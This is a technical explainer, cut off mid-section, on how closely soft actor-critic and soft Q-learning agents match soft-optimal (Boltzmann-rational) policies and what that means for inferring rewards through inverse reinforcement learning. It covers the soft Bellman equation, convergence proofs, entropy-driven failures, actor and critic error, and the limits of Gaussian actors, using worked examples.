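# How closely soft actor-critic and soft Q-learning agents match Boltzmann-rational policies

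## Boltzmann-rational choice and reward inference

Soft actor-critic (SAC) and soft Q-learning (SQL) are reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a program, called the agent, to collect reward through trial and error. Most such algorithms train the agent only to maximize reward. SAC and SQL add a bonus for randomness, so the agent does best by favoring good actions while still trying others. If training reached the exact solution, the agent would choose each action with probability proportional to exp(value / temperature), where the value measures how well the agent can expect to do after the action and the temperature is the weight of the randomness bonus. Researchers call this behavior Boltzmann-rational because the Boltzmann distribution in physics has the same form.

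Many methods for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behavior, also use the formula. They assume that the agent chooses according to it and work backwards from the choices to the reward. In theory, agents trained by SAC or SQL seem ideal for these methods. In practice, how well the methods work depends heavily on how close the trained agent comes to the exact solution.

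### Decisions, values and randomness

Both kinds of learning describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) defines an MDP by its set of states, its set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. For example, a warehouse robot at a junction can turn left or right. If it turns left, it drops off a parcel for a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it turns right, it earns nothing yet but enters a storeroom, where it can fetch a parcel from either of two shelves for a reward of 2, and then the task ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, that reward of 2 is worth 1.8 at the junction because it is one step away.

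A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as 30% for left and 70% for right at the junction. The ordinary Q-value of an action, Q*, is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterward. Here Q* is 1 for left and 1.8 for right, so the optimal policy always turns right.

Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state. It equals minus the sum of p log p over the actions, where p is the probability of each action, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A robot that always turns right has entropy 0, and one that turns left or right with equal probability has entropy log 2, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum for two actions.

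KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To get the divergence of p from q, take log(p/q) for each action and average it using the probabilities in p. The order matters. If p is 99% right and 1% left, and q is a fair coin, the divergence of p from q is 0.64 nats, while the divergence of q from p is 1.61. The second figure is larger because q often selects left, which has only a 1% probability under p.

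A Boltzmann-rational policy with temperature alpha computes exp(value / alpha) for each action and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Machine learning researchers call this operation the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. When choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1, the policy gives the better action probability 0.73 at temperature 1, more than 0.9999 at temperature 0.1, and only 0.52 at temperature 10.

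Notation differs between papers and is easy to misread. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, multiply the value by a constant beta, so their beta is an inverse temperature. A very large beta gives optimal behavior, and a beta of 0 gives uniformly random choice. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also multiply by beta but call it a temperature. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide by beta.

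### From choices to a reward

The simplest inference involves a single choice between two actions, A and B, with no later steps, so each action's Q-value is just its reward. If an observer sees 100 such choices, 73 of A and 27 of B, and assumes a temperature of 1, the softmax gives the probability of each action for any candidate gap between A's reward and B's. Multiplying the probabilities of all 100 choices gives the likelihood of that gap. The log-likelihood is −69.3 for a gap of 0, −58.3 for a gap of 1 and −66.7 for a gap of 2. It is highest at a gap of log(73/27), or 0.99, so the best estimate is that A's reward is about 1 higher than B's.

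The general rule, which Rawat and Rust state for temperature 1, is that the logarithm of the ratio of two action probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values. At temperature alpha, it equals that difference divided by alpha. An observer can therefore infer only the ratio of the difference to the temperature from the agent's choices. An observer who assumed a temperature of 10 would infer a difference of about 10 from the same 73% and 27% choice probabilities. The observer also can't infer the overall level of the rewards, because rewards of 5 and 6 lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0 and 1.

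When actions affect later rewards, the observer cannot infer rewards directly from the action probabilities, because each Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. The observer usually guesses a reward function, solves the MDP for its Q-values, converts them into action probabilities, computes the likelihood of the recorded choices, and then repeats the process with a guess adjusted to raise that likelihood. Rawat and Rust show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance traveled or parcels delivered, one popular version of the adjustment is the difference between the feature totals in the recorded behavior and the totals the current guess predicts. The search stops when the two agree. Bayesian IRL instead combines the likelihood with a prior over rewards and returns a distribution over plausible rewards rather than a single best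 guess.

Even if a trained agent matches the assumed formula perfectly and the data are unlimited, some ambiguity about its reward remains. At temperature 1, an observer can set each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. This fits any Boltzmann-rational policy at that temperature perfectly, as Rawat and Rust point out, but it generally differs from the true reward and may give wrong predictions once the environment changes. Economists usually avoid this problem by fixing the reward of one action in every state in advance. Another remedy is to watch the same agent in two environments that respond differently enough to its actions.

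### Three models of behavior

Any IRL method needs a behavioral model, which is a rule that connects the reward to the policy. According to Skalse and Abate, the three most common are optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

Under a strict optimality model, which involves no exponent, the agent always takes an action with the highest Q*. The model gives any other choice probability zero, which is a problem for inference because real records nearly always contain such choices.

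Skalse and Abate, like most of the IRL literature, use "Boltzmann rationality" to mean a policy with the ordinary value Q* in the exponent, which is more exactly called a softmax over ordinary Q-values. Somewhat oddly, the agent in this model chooses randomly now but values each action as if it will choose optimally from the next step on. Rawat and Rust interpret the model as treating randomness as error in carrying out an optimal plan.

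Under maximum causal entropy, the agent maximizes expected reward plus temperature times entropy over the whole future. The exponent contains the soft Q-value, which includes future entropy bonuses as well as rewards, and the resulting policy is called soft-optimal. The soft Bellman equation relates these values recursively. The model came from a different problem, that of choosing one policy when many would explain the data equally well. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces it to the principle of choosing the highest-entropy distribution consistent with the data. "Causal" means that the entropy at each step is conditioned only on what the agent knows at that step. This entropy also excludes the environment's own randomness.

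The warehouse robot example shows how much the choice of value can matter. The two shelves in the storeroom are equally good, so a soft-optimal robot picks between them at random and receives an entropy bonus of 0.69 at temperature 1. This raises the storeroom's value from 2 to 2.69, or 2.42 after discounting.

| Behavioral model | Value of left | Value of right | Probability of right at temperature 1 |
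|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 1 | 1.8 (ordinary) | 1.00 |
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values | 1 | 1.8 (ordinary) | 0.69 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 2.42 (soft) | 0.81 |

An observer who watched the soft-optimal robot but put ordinary Q-values in the exponent would infer a reward of 2.69 for each storeroom parcel instead of the true 2. The extra 0.69 is the bonus for having two shelves to choose from.

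"Boltzmann-rational" is therefore ambiguous on its own, and at least one other variant is in use. Chan and colleagues compute a state's value as the average over the agent's own softmax choices, with no entropy bonus. At temperature 1, a state with two final actions worth 1 and 0 has a value of 0.73 under this definition, compared with an ordinary value of 1 and a soft value of 1.31.

### Why agents trained with an entropy bonus look like the best case

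People fit none of these models well. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data synthesized under the standard assumptions. This mismatch can cause large errors in reward inference. Chan and colleagues simulated agents with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or optimism about chance events, and tried to infer their rewards from their behavior. Wrongly treating a biased agent as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring its behavior and keeping the prior.

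Rawat and Rust, who come from economics, see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own choices. Economists derive the same softmax formula without assuming that people do. They assume instead that the person optimizes fully but acts partly on passing preferences that the observer cannot see and that follow a Gumbel distribution.

This worry doesn't apply to an agent trained by SAC, because the developer put the entropy term in the agent's objective. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) defines that objective as the expected sum of rewards plus alpha times the policy's entropy in each state the agent visits. With discounting added, this is essentially the objective that the observed agent is assumed to maximize in the maximum causal entropy model. The developer may also know alpha, either from setting it by hand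 or from the training log if the algorithm adjusts it during training. Knowing alpha would fix the scale of the inferred reward, which can't be determined from choices alone.

Randomness in an agent's choices can help an observer infer how much better one option is than another. An optimal agent picks option A every time whether A's reward exceeds B's by 1 or by 10, so the observer cannot tell the two cases apart. A softmax agent at temperature 1 picks B in 27% of choices when the gap is 1, and about once in 22,000 choices when it is 10. Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behavior can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than optimal behavior, but the observer must model that behavior correctly to benefit.

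Some IRL methods explicitly rely on this resemblance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) applies the mathematical structure behind soft actor-critic in reverse, assuming that the observed policy solves an entropy-regularized problem. If that assumption fails, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong temperature is the only error in the maximum causal entropy model that is guaranteed to preserve the inferred ranking of policies.

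### Actor, critic and replay buffer

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced SAC, which uses two kinds of neural network. The critic takes a state and an action and outputs an estimate of the soft Q-value. The actor takes a state and outputs a probability distribution, from which the agent samples its action. After each step, the algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer. To learn, it draws a random batch of these records, many of which come from older versions of the actor. It moves the critic's estimate toward the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. It also moves the actor toward the softmax of the critic's values by reducing the KL divergence of the actor from that softmax.

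According to Haarnoja and colleagues, the value network in SQL instead estimates the optimal soft Q-function directly, and a second network is used only to sample actions approximately from the resulting softmax.

Either way, errors in the critic and in the actor can both move the policy away from its target. Suppose that late in training the robot's critic estimates the value of turning right as 2.1, when the true soft value is 2.42. The softmax of the critic's values then gives turning right a probability of 0.75, but the actor might give it only 0.70. The gap between 2.42 and 2.1 is critic error, and the gap between 0.75 and 0.70 is actor error. Someone who sees only the robot's turns can observe only the combined effect, a probability of 0.70 instead of the ideal 0.81.

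Haarnoja and colleagues prove that an idealized version of SAC, with both updates carried out in full, converges to the best policy the actor can represent. But they can run that version exactly only in the tabular case, where a table can list every state and action. The practical algorithm replaces the full updates with small gradient steps on neural networks and limits the actor to a convenient family of distributions, typically Gaussians. It may also change the temperature during training. When Haarnoja and colleagues tested their agents on benchmark tasks, they used the actor's mean action instead of sampling from it. The objective still has the form that reward inference assumes, but this leaves open how closely the trained agent matches that form.

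## The soft-optimal policy that entropy-regularized training aims at

Perfect training would give a SAC or SQL agent the soft-optimal policy, so measuring how far a trained agent falls short requires an exact definition of that policy. In a small problem, a few lines of code can compute the policy exactly.

### The soft Bellman equation

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, which introduced soft Q-learning, show that the best policy under the maximum entropy objective, reward plus alpha times entropy, follows from two linked functions. The soft Q-value of an action is its reward plus the discounted soft value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible next states:

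Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × E[V(s′)]

The soft value of a state is a softened maximum of its Q-values:

V(s) = alpha × log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / alpha)

The sum runs over the available actions and becomes an integral when actions are continuous. Substituting the second formula into the first gives the soft Bellman equation. The soft-optimal policy assigns action a the probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / alpha). This is the softmax again, because exp(V(s) / alpha) is its denominator.

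For any policy in a given state, the average Q-value plus alpha times the entropy equals V, the softened maximum, minus alpha times the KL divergence of the policy from the softmax. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the softmax is the only policy that reaches V. If the Q-values are correct, a policy with a divergence of 0.1 nats from the softmax in some state falls short of V by 0.1 × alpha there.

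A small task without discounting illustrates the equation. Action L gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Action R gives no reward and leads to a second state, where four actions each give a reward of 1 and end the task. The second state has a soft value of alpha × log(4 × exp(1 / alpha)), or 1 + alpha × log 4. That is also the soft Q-value of R, while the soft Q-value of L is 1. Dividing the difference by alpha gives log 4, so at every temperature the agent picks R four times as often as L, which means it picks R with probability 4/5.

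*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) derives the maximum entropy objective from an ideal distribution over whole trajectories, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(total reward / alpha). The task has five routes, each with a total reward of 1, so all five are equally likely. Four of them begin with R, which gives the same answer as before, a probability of 4/5 for R. In an environment with chance events, the agent can't choose which next state occurs, so its policy can match the ideal distribution only as closely as the environment allows.

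### Why soft Q-iteration converges

The soft Bellman equation defines the Q-values in terms of each other, so solving it takes iteration. Soft Q-iteration starts from any bounded guess, computes the equation's right-hand side for every state and action, and uses the result as the next guess.

Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) prove that this works by comparing two guesses at the Q-values that differ by at most ε. Raising every Q-value in a state by ε raises the state's soft value by exactly ε, so the two sets of soft values also differ by at most ε. Averaging over next states can't widen the difference, and discounting multiplies it by gamma. If one guess is the true solution, each round therefore multiplies the other's largest error by at most gamma. Cutting the error to less than a tenth takes at most 22 rounds with a gamma of 0.9 and 230 with a gamma of 0.99.

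The same argument rules out a second solution, because the gap between two different solutions would have to be smaller than itself. Each combination of reward, environment, discount factor and temperature therefore has exactly one soft-optimal policy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves uniqueness for a version that replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for KL divergence from a chosen reference policy.

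In the L/R task at temperature 1, suppose every Q-value starts at 0. After one round, L and the four final actions have their correct value of 1, and R has a value of log 4, or 1.39, which is the soft value of four actions with Q-values of 0. After the second round, R has its correct value of 2.39. Two rounds are enough, even without a discount, because the task always ends within two steps.

SQL learns from sampled experience instead of sweeping over every state and action. According to Blumenthal and colleagues, it still converges if a table stores a value for each state-action pair and the agent keeps trying every pair. This guarantee does not generally hold when a neural network replaces the table.

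### Soft policy iteration

SAC is based on a different procedure, soft policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. Soft policy evaluation computes the current policy's soft Q-function, which is the reward and entropy the agent can expect if it keeps following that policy. In this step, a state's value is the policy's average Q-value plus alpha times its entropy, rather than a softened maximum. Soft policy improvement then replaces the policy in each state with the softmax of those Q-values.

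During training, the SAC actor therefore moves toward the softmax of the current policy's soft Q-values. The SQL sampling network instead moves toward the softmax of the optimal soft Q-values, as *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) notes.

Haarnoja and colleagues prove in their 2018 paper on SAC that the improvement step never makes the policy worse. The new policy is at least as close as the old one to the softmax of the old Q-values, because the step can always keep the old policy. By the identity above, switching to the new policy for one step therefore can't lower the average Q-value plus entropy bonus. The same holds for switching at each later step, until the agent uses the new policy throughout. So the Q-values never fall from one round to the next, and because reward and entropy both have upper limits, they converge.

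The L/R task again takes two rounds. Suppose the initial policy always takes the first of the four final actions. Its entropy in the second state is zero, so R has a soft Q-value of 1, the same as L. The improvement step makes L and R equally likely and spreads the final choice evenly over the four actions. The next evaluation adds an entropy bonus of alpha × log 4 to R's soft Q-value, and the next improvement raises the probability of R to 4/5.

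The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, which keeps the entropy bonus bounded. A narrow enough distribution over continuous actions can have an entropy far below zero. Robot control, the most common use of SAC, has continuous actions, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it.

### Ma's proof that the two algorithms share a limit

The theorem guarantees convergence only to the best policy the actor can represent, so it also leaves open whether SAC's idealized form converges to the same policy as SQL. *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (Ma, 2023), a short conference paper, proves that it does when the actor's policy class contains every softmax policy.

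Ma starts from the highest soft value that any policy can attain in each state, and shows by constrained optimization that the softmax attains it. The rest of the proof traps the limit of soft policy iteration between two bounds:

- The limit has soft Q-values at least as high as those of any other policy in the class. The soft-optimal policy belongs to the class, so the limit's Q-values can't be lower than the soft-optimal ones.
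- No policy can have a higher soft value than the best attainable in any state, and Q-values built from equal or lower next-state values can't be higher. The limit's Q-values therefore can't exceed the soft-optimal ones either.

The Q-values must be equal, and equal Q-values give the same softmax.

A shorter argument uses the 2017 results. When soft policy iteration stops changing the policy, that policy is the softmax of its own soft Q-values. Those Q-values therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

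Ma's conclusion depends on three premises, and practical training breaks all of them to some degree.

The SAC proof requires each improvement step to use the exact soft Q-function of the current policy. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) restates the proof and lists its requirements: finitely many states and actions, a replay buffer that covers every state-action pair, and a critic whose loss falls to zero. Haarnoja and colleagues explain that full evaluation would take too much computation. Practical SAC therefore skips it, so the critic is always estimating the value of a policy that has already changed.

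The lower bound holds only if the soft-optimal policy belongs to the class of policies the actor can represent. With Gaussian actors it typically doesn't, and the limit is then the best policy in that class. The critic's limit also changes, because the critic evaluates an agent that will act under the same restriction at every later step.

The soft-optimal policy is defined only for a given temperature, alpha. Changing alpha changes both the divisor in the exponent and the future entropy bonuses inside the Q-values, so the target policy changes whenever a training run adjusts alpha.

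The theorem also concerns only the limit. It gives no estimate of how close an agent should be after a million training steps.

### What future entropy does to an observer's estimate

In the L/R task both actions have an ordinary Q-value of 1, so a softmax over ordinary Q-values picks R half the time at any temperature. A soft-optimal agent picks R 80% of the time, so an observer who assumes the softmax model concludes that R is worth alpha × log(0.8 / 0.2), or alpha × log 4, more than L. More data makes the observer more certain of this false advantage. At temperature 1 it is 1.39, which is larger than any reward in the task.

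This mistake leads to wrong predictions when the task changes. Suppose the observer attributes the extra 1.39 to entering the second state, and then someone closes three of that state's four exits. The observer still predicts that the agent will pick R 80% of the time, but an agent retrained in the altered task would pick it half the time.

Haarnoja and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2017 in designing an algorithm. Boltzmann exploration, an older technique, randomizes only the current choice, while an agent trained on the maximum entropy objective also seeks states where it can act randomly later.

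The probability of picking R is 4/5 at every temperature only because there is no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the soft-optimal agent picks R 76% of the time at temperature 1 and 56% at temperature 0.1. Below a temperature of about 0.08, it picks L more often, because the one-step delay then lowers R's value by more than the entropy bonus raises it.

The exact form of the bonus also affects the policy. Some algorithms penalize KL divergence from a uniformly random policy instead of rewarding entropy. In a state with n actions, that divergence equals log n minus the entropy, so the agent receives the entropy bonus minus alpha × log n. In the L/R task, this removes the advantage of having four exits, and the agent picks R half the time.

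When every state has the same number of actions, the entropy-bonus and KL-penalty versions differ only by a constant at each step. That constant can still change behavior, because an agent that collects a small positive bonus at every step has a reason to prolong the episode. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) tested both versions on Atari games by changing one line in DQN, a standard algorithm that learns ordinary Q-values with a neural network. The entropy-bonus version at temperature 0.1 seemed to do slightly better than standard DQN and the KL-penalty version did worse, which suggests that the constant, rather than the randomness, may have produced the benefit. To infer the reward, an observer needs to know both the temperature and which version the developer used.

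### A target that can defeat the task

Even an agent trained perfectly on the entropy-regularized objective may do badly at its task. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a toy problem, a general theorem and experiments on simulated control tasks.

In the toy problem, an action is a number between −1 and 1. From the starting state, negative actions lead to a good state and all others lead to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the temperature is 1.

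An ordinary optimal agent goes to the good state for its reward of 1, but the soft-optimal agent slightly favors the bad state. In the bad state it can act completely at random without penalty, for an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. In the good state it has to keep its actions within a tenth of their range, for an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61. The bad state's entropy advantage of 2.30 exceeds the good state's reward advantage of 2. Zhang and colleagues calculate soft Q-values of −0.603 for the good side and −0.304 for the bad side, so the soft-optimal agent goes to the bad state about 57% of the time. A softmax over ordinary Q-values would do so only 12% of the time. An observer who assumed the agent was following such a softmax would conclude that the bad side was worth 0.3 more than the good side, when it is worth almost 2 less.

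The effect depends on the temperature relative to the rewards. In this toy problem, the soft-optimal agent prefers the good state at any temperature below about 0.87. But Zhang and colleagues point out that rescaling the rewards recreates the effect at any other temperature.

Their theorem extends the idea to arbitrary tasks with continuous actions. For any state, a designer can insert a new intermediate state before each of its successors. Some of the actions in the intermediate state lead to the original successor, and the rest lead to a dead end. By adjusting the sizes of these two parts of the action range and the reward at the dead end, the designer can give the intermediate state any soft value, and so make the soft-optimal policy at the original state follow any distribution. A small compensating reward leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged. Repeating this at every state produces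 a task whose soft-optimal policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original task. The theorem proves that such traps can exist, but not how often real tasks contain them.

Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on six more realistic control problems, using a fixed temperature of 0.2 and five random seeds for each. They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast car along a path, flying a quadrotor and walking a small four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. On the quadrotor, SAC learned quickly when the simulated physics were simple but always failed when they were realistic.

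To find out why, they trained a second critic on the same data but without the entropy bonus. At a moment when the car was about to leave its path, the soft critic gave its highest values to actions that took the car further off course. The plain critic gave its highest values to a narrow set of actions that steered the car back, close to what PPO had learned. They then built a variant called SAC-AdaEnt, which switches to the plain critic in states where the two critics differ strongly, and made the same change to SQL. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation, and higher scores are better.

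| Algorithm | Car | Quadrotor | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |
| SQL | −2715 ± 453 | −6083 ± 1632 | 2998 ± 158 |
| SQL-AdaEnt | −2078 ± 267 | −4499 ± 864 | 3116 ± 25 |

The toy problem and the theorem show that the soft-optimal policy itself can cause the failure. The control experiments suggest the same but are less conclusive, because nobody knows the exact soft-optimal policy for the car or the quadrotor. Some of the failure could come from the Gaussian actor or from errors in the soft critic, and switching to a plain critic might help with those too. The improvement on the car is also small compared with the spread between runs. SQL's quadrotor score stays very poor even after the switch, so something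 besides the entropy bonus probably went wrong there.

Reward inference can still work when the agent performs poorly. In the toy problem, an agent that heads for the bad state 57% of the time matches the maximum causal entropy model exactly, so an observer who uses that model at the right temperature can interpret its choices correctly.

### Splitting the gap into actor, critic and temperature error

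When an agent does miss its target, the gap divides neatly. For any action, take the logarithm of the actor's probability divided by the soft-optimal probability. This equals the sum of two terms:

log(actor / target) = log(actor / softmax of critic) + log(softmax of critic / target)

The first term is actor error and the second is critic error. The critic term equals the error in the learned Q-value divided by the temperature alpha, minus an amount that is the same for every action in the state. The term is therefore zero if the critic overestimates all actions equally. An error in the gap between two actions' Q-values matters more at low temperatures. An error of 0.2 in that gap shifts the log-odds by 0.4 at temperature 0.5 and by 4 at temperature 0.05.

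In SAC, critic error defined this way has two sources. The critic may misestimate the current policy's value, and the current policy may be far from soft-optimal, so that even a perfect estimate of its value differs from the soft-optimal value.

The two errors can partly cancel. For example, an agent at temperature 0.5 might choose among three actions with true soft values of 1, 0.5 and 0, for which its critic has learned values of 1, 0.7 and 0.

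| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Softmax of the critic | 0.594 | 0.326 | 0.080 |
| Actor's probability | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Actor error | +0.165 | −0.265 | −0.474 |
| Critic error | −0.114 | +0.286 | −0.114 |
| Total | +0.051 | +0.021 | −0.588 |

The critic overestimates the value of B, but the actor chooses B less often than the critic's softmax would, which leaves the policy close to the true target. The actor's KL divergence is about 0.025 nats from its own critic's softmax but only about 0.012 from the true target. If the actor had matched its critic's softmax exactly, its divergence from the target would have been higher, at 0.017.

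Agreement between an actor and its own critic is therefore weak evidence that the agent is soft-optimal. But their mismatch, the actor error, is the only part of the gap that someone with access to the networks can check without solving the task. Blumenthal and colleagues show that when the actor matches the critic's softmax exactly, the Q-value minus alpha times the log-probability is the same for every action. In the example, the values are 1.18, 1.39 and 1.50, so the actor doesn't match exactly. Finding the critic error requires the true soft values.

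An observer can add a third error by assuming the wrong temperature. An observer who knew the true rewards but assumed a temperature of 1 instead of 0.5 would expect probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The actor's KL divergence from that prediction is 0.109 nats, about nine times its divergence from the true target. In a task with several steps, the wrong temperature would also give future entropy the wrong weight, which would change the soft values.

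KL divergence can be small even when the policy has an important error. It weights each action by how often the actor takes it, so the large error on C adds little to the total. But an observer who assumed the right temperature would infer that C is worth 1.32 less than A, when the true difference is 1. The estimate for B would be close, at 0.51 less than A instead of 0.5.

### Comparisons with an exact solution

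The total gap is easy to measure directly in a small task. A researcher could solve the soft Bellman equation by iteration, train an agent at the same temperature, and compute the KL divergence between the two policies in each state. Published measurements of this kind on SAC or SQL agents are hard to find, although related research on learned samplers may contain some.

The closest case is the toy problem of Zhang and colleagues, where the exact soft-optimal policy picks the bad side about 57% of the time. Their trained SAC agent, which used a Gaussian actor, sent almost all of its trajectories there. If "almost all" means close to 100%, the KL divergence at the starting state is at least about 0.55 nats, far more than in the three-action example.

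Zhang and colleagues also calculate soft Q-values from the trained agent's policies in the good and bad states. They report −1.696 for the good side and −0.485 for the bad side, against exact values of −0.603 and −0.304. A softmax over the reported values would pick the bad side 77% of the time, compared with 57% for the exact values. On these figures, restricted behavior in the later states accounts for that increase, and the actor at the start accounts for the further rise to nearly 100%. The reported values don't quite fit the means and spreads listed for the same policies, which give about −1.19 and −0.31, or 71%. Either way, the trained agent overshoots its target in the same direction, though this is only one toy problem at one temperature.

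Most other comparisons don't measure how close agents come to the soft-optimal policy. Blumenthal and colleagues mention a large gap between learned solutions and the known optimal control in mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, but that control is the ordinary optimum, without an entropy bonus. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) trained a related type of agent for two million steps on tasks of increasing size and compared its average return with that of the ordinary optimal policy. The agent came very close on the smaller tasks but fell short on the larger ones.

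Return is a poor measure of how closely an agent matches the soft-optimal policy. In the L/R task, every policy earns a return of exactly 1, so an agent that always picks L earns the maximum return even though it is 1.61 nats from the soft-optimal policy at the first choice.

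## Gaussian actors in soft actor-critic

When actions are continuous, as a robot's motor commands are, sampling directly from the softmax of a neural critic is hard. SAC therefore trains the actor to approximate that softmax with a distribution that is easy to sample from, usually a Gaussian squashed into the allowed range of actions. Most softmax distributions don't have that shape, so some actor error remains however long training runs.

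### The actor's objective

For each state, the actor network outputs a mean mu and a standard deviation sigma for every action dimension, such as each joint of a robot. The agent draws standard Gaussian noise, computes u = mu + sigma × noise, and takes the action a = tanh(u), which lies between −1 and 1. The noise is independent across dimensions, so the Gaussian is diagonal, and in a given state one joint's random variation doesn't help predict another's.

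In the idealized algorithm, the improvement step picks the distribution in this class with the smallest KL divergence from the softmax of the critic. The practical version multiplies the divergence by alpha and drops a term that doesn't depend on the actor, which leaves this loss:

loss = average of [alpha × log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)]

The average is over states from the replay buffer and actions from the actor. *Soft Actor-Critic* trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates for Q to guard against overestimation. Because each action is a smooth function of the noise, the algorithm can pass the critic's slope at that action back to mu and sigma, so the actor learns only from the critic's slope at actions it already samples.

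The dropped term is the softened maximum V, so the loss equals alpha times the divergence, minus V. The loss can fall because the actor fits better or because the critic's values have risen, so a developer can't tell from the loss how much actor error remains.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem in *Soft Actor-Critic* states that the policy converges to one that no other policy in the class outperforms in any state. The proof supports a narrower result than the paper's claim that this convergence holds "regardless of the policy parameterization".

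The proof assumes finitely many actions, which keeps the entropy bonus bounded, but this assumption could probably be relaxed. When each action dimension ranges from −1 to 1, entropy can't exceed log 2 per dimension, and limits on mu and sigma would give it a lower bound. With those limits, the main steps of the proof should carry over to continuous actions.

A harder premise to meet is that the improvement step fits a separate distribution in every state, which prevents the policy from getting worse in any of them. A neural network shares its parameters across states and is trained to minimize an average over them, so training can worsen the fit in one state while improving it in another.

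Suppose, as an extreme case, that an actor has to use the same mean in two states, with a fixed width and no squashing. The critic's values peak at 0.4 in state A and at −0.4 in state B, and fall off equally fast. If the replay buffer holds the two states equally often, the loss is lowest at a mean of 0. An actor that starts at 0.4 moves there and gets worse in state A, contrary to the theorem's improvement step. If 90% of the buffer comes from state A, the loss is lowest at 0.32. No policy in this class is best in both states, so the class lacks the optimal policy that the theorem guarantees. A real actor takes the state as input and has thousands of parameters, so its compromises between states should be much milder, but the theorem doesn't bound them.

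The proof also assumes that each step finds the best distribution in the class, but gradient descent can stop at a local optimum.

### When a Gaussian is exact

A Gaussian actor can match the softmax exactly when the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and the reward is a quadratic penalty on both state and action. At the last step, the Q-value for a single action dimension has the form c − k(a − m)²/2, where m is the best action. Dividing by the temperature alpha and taking the exponential gives a Gaussian with mean m and variance alpha / k. With alpha = 0.2 and k = 20, the standard deviation is 0.1.

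The best action m depends on the state, but k doesn't, so the policy has the same entropy in every state. The soft value is then a quadratic function of the state plus a constant, and the same argument applies at each earlier step. Future entropy adds the same amount to every action's value, so a softmax over either ordinary or soft Q-values gives the soft-optimal policy in this case.

This result holds only for an unsquashed Gaussian. If the Gaussian is diagonal and there are several action dimensions, the best setting of one dimension must also not depend on the others. That condition often fails even when the reward treats the dimensions separately, because two motors can push on the same part of a robot.

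Suppose two joints can compensate for each other, and the softmax is a Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The best diagonal Gaussian fit has 44% of the true standard deviation in each joint, and its KL divergence from the softmax is 0.83 nats. At temperature 0.2, moving both joints together by one true standard deviation lowers the soft Q-value by about 0.11. An observer who read the actor's density as a softmax would infer a drop of 1.05, ten times the actual one.

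Skew in the softmax causes a different error, because the Gaussian's most likely action is no longer the best one. For example, a car braking for an obstacle loses a little time if it brakes slightly too hard, but risks a crash if it brakes slightly too gently. Suppose the softmax peaks at action 0 and falls off like a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 on the dangerous side and 0.3 on the safe side. The best-fitting Gaussian has its mean at 0.16, even though its divergence from the softmax is only 0.06 nats. At temperature 0.2, an observer would infer from this Gaussian that action 0 is worth 0.07 less than action 0.16, when it is actually worth 0.03 more.

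### Two equally good actions

A Gaussian has one peak, so it fits the softmax policy worst when several separate actions are good. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, and the softmax policy is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. This example omits squashing.

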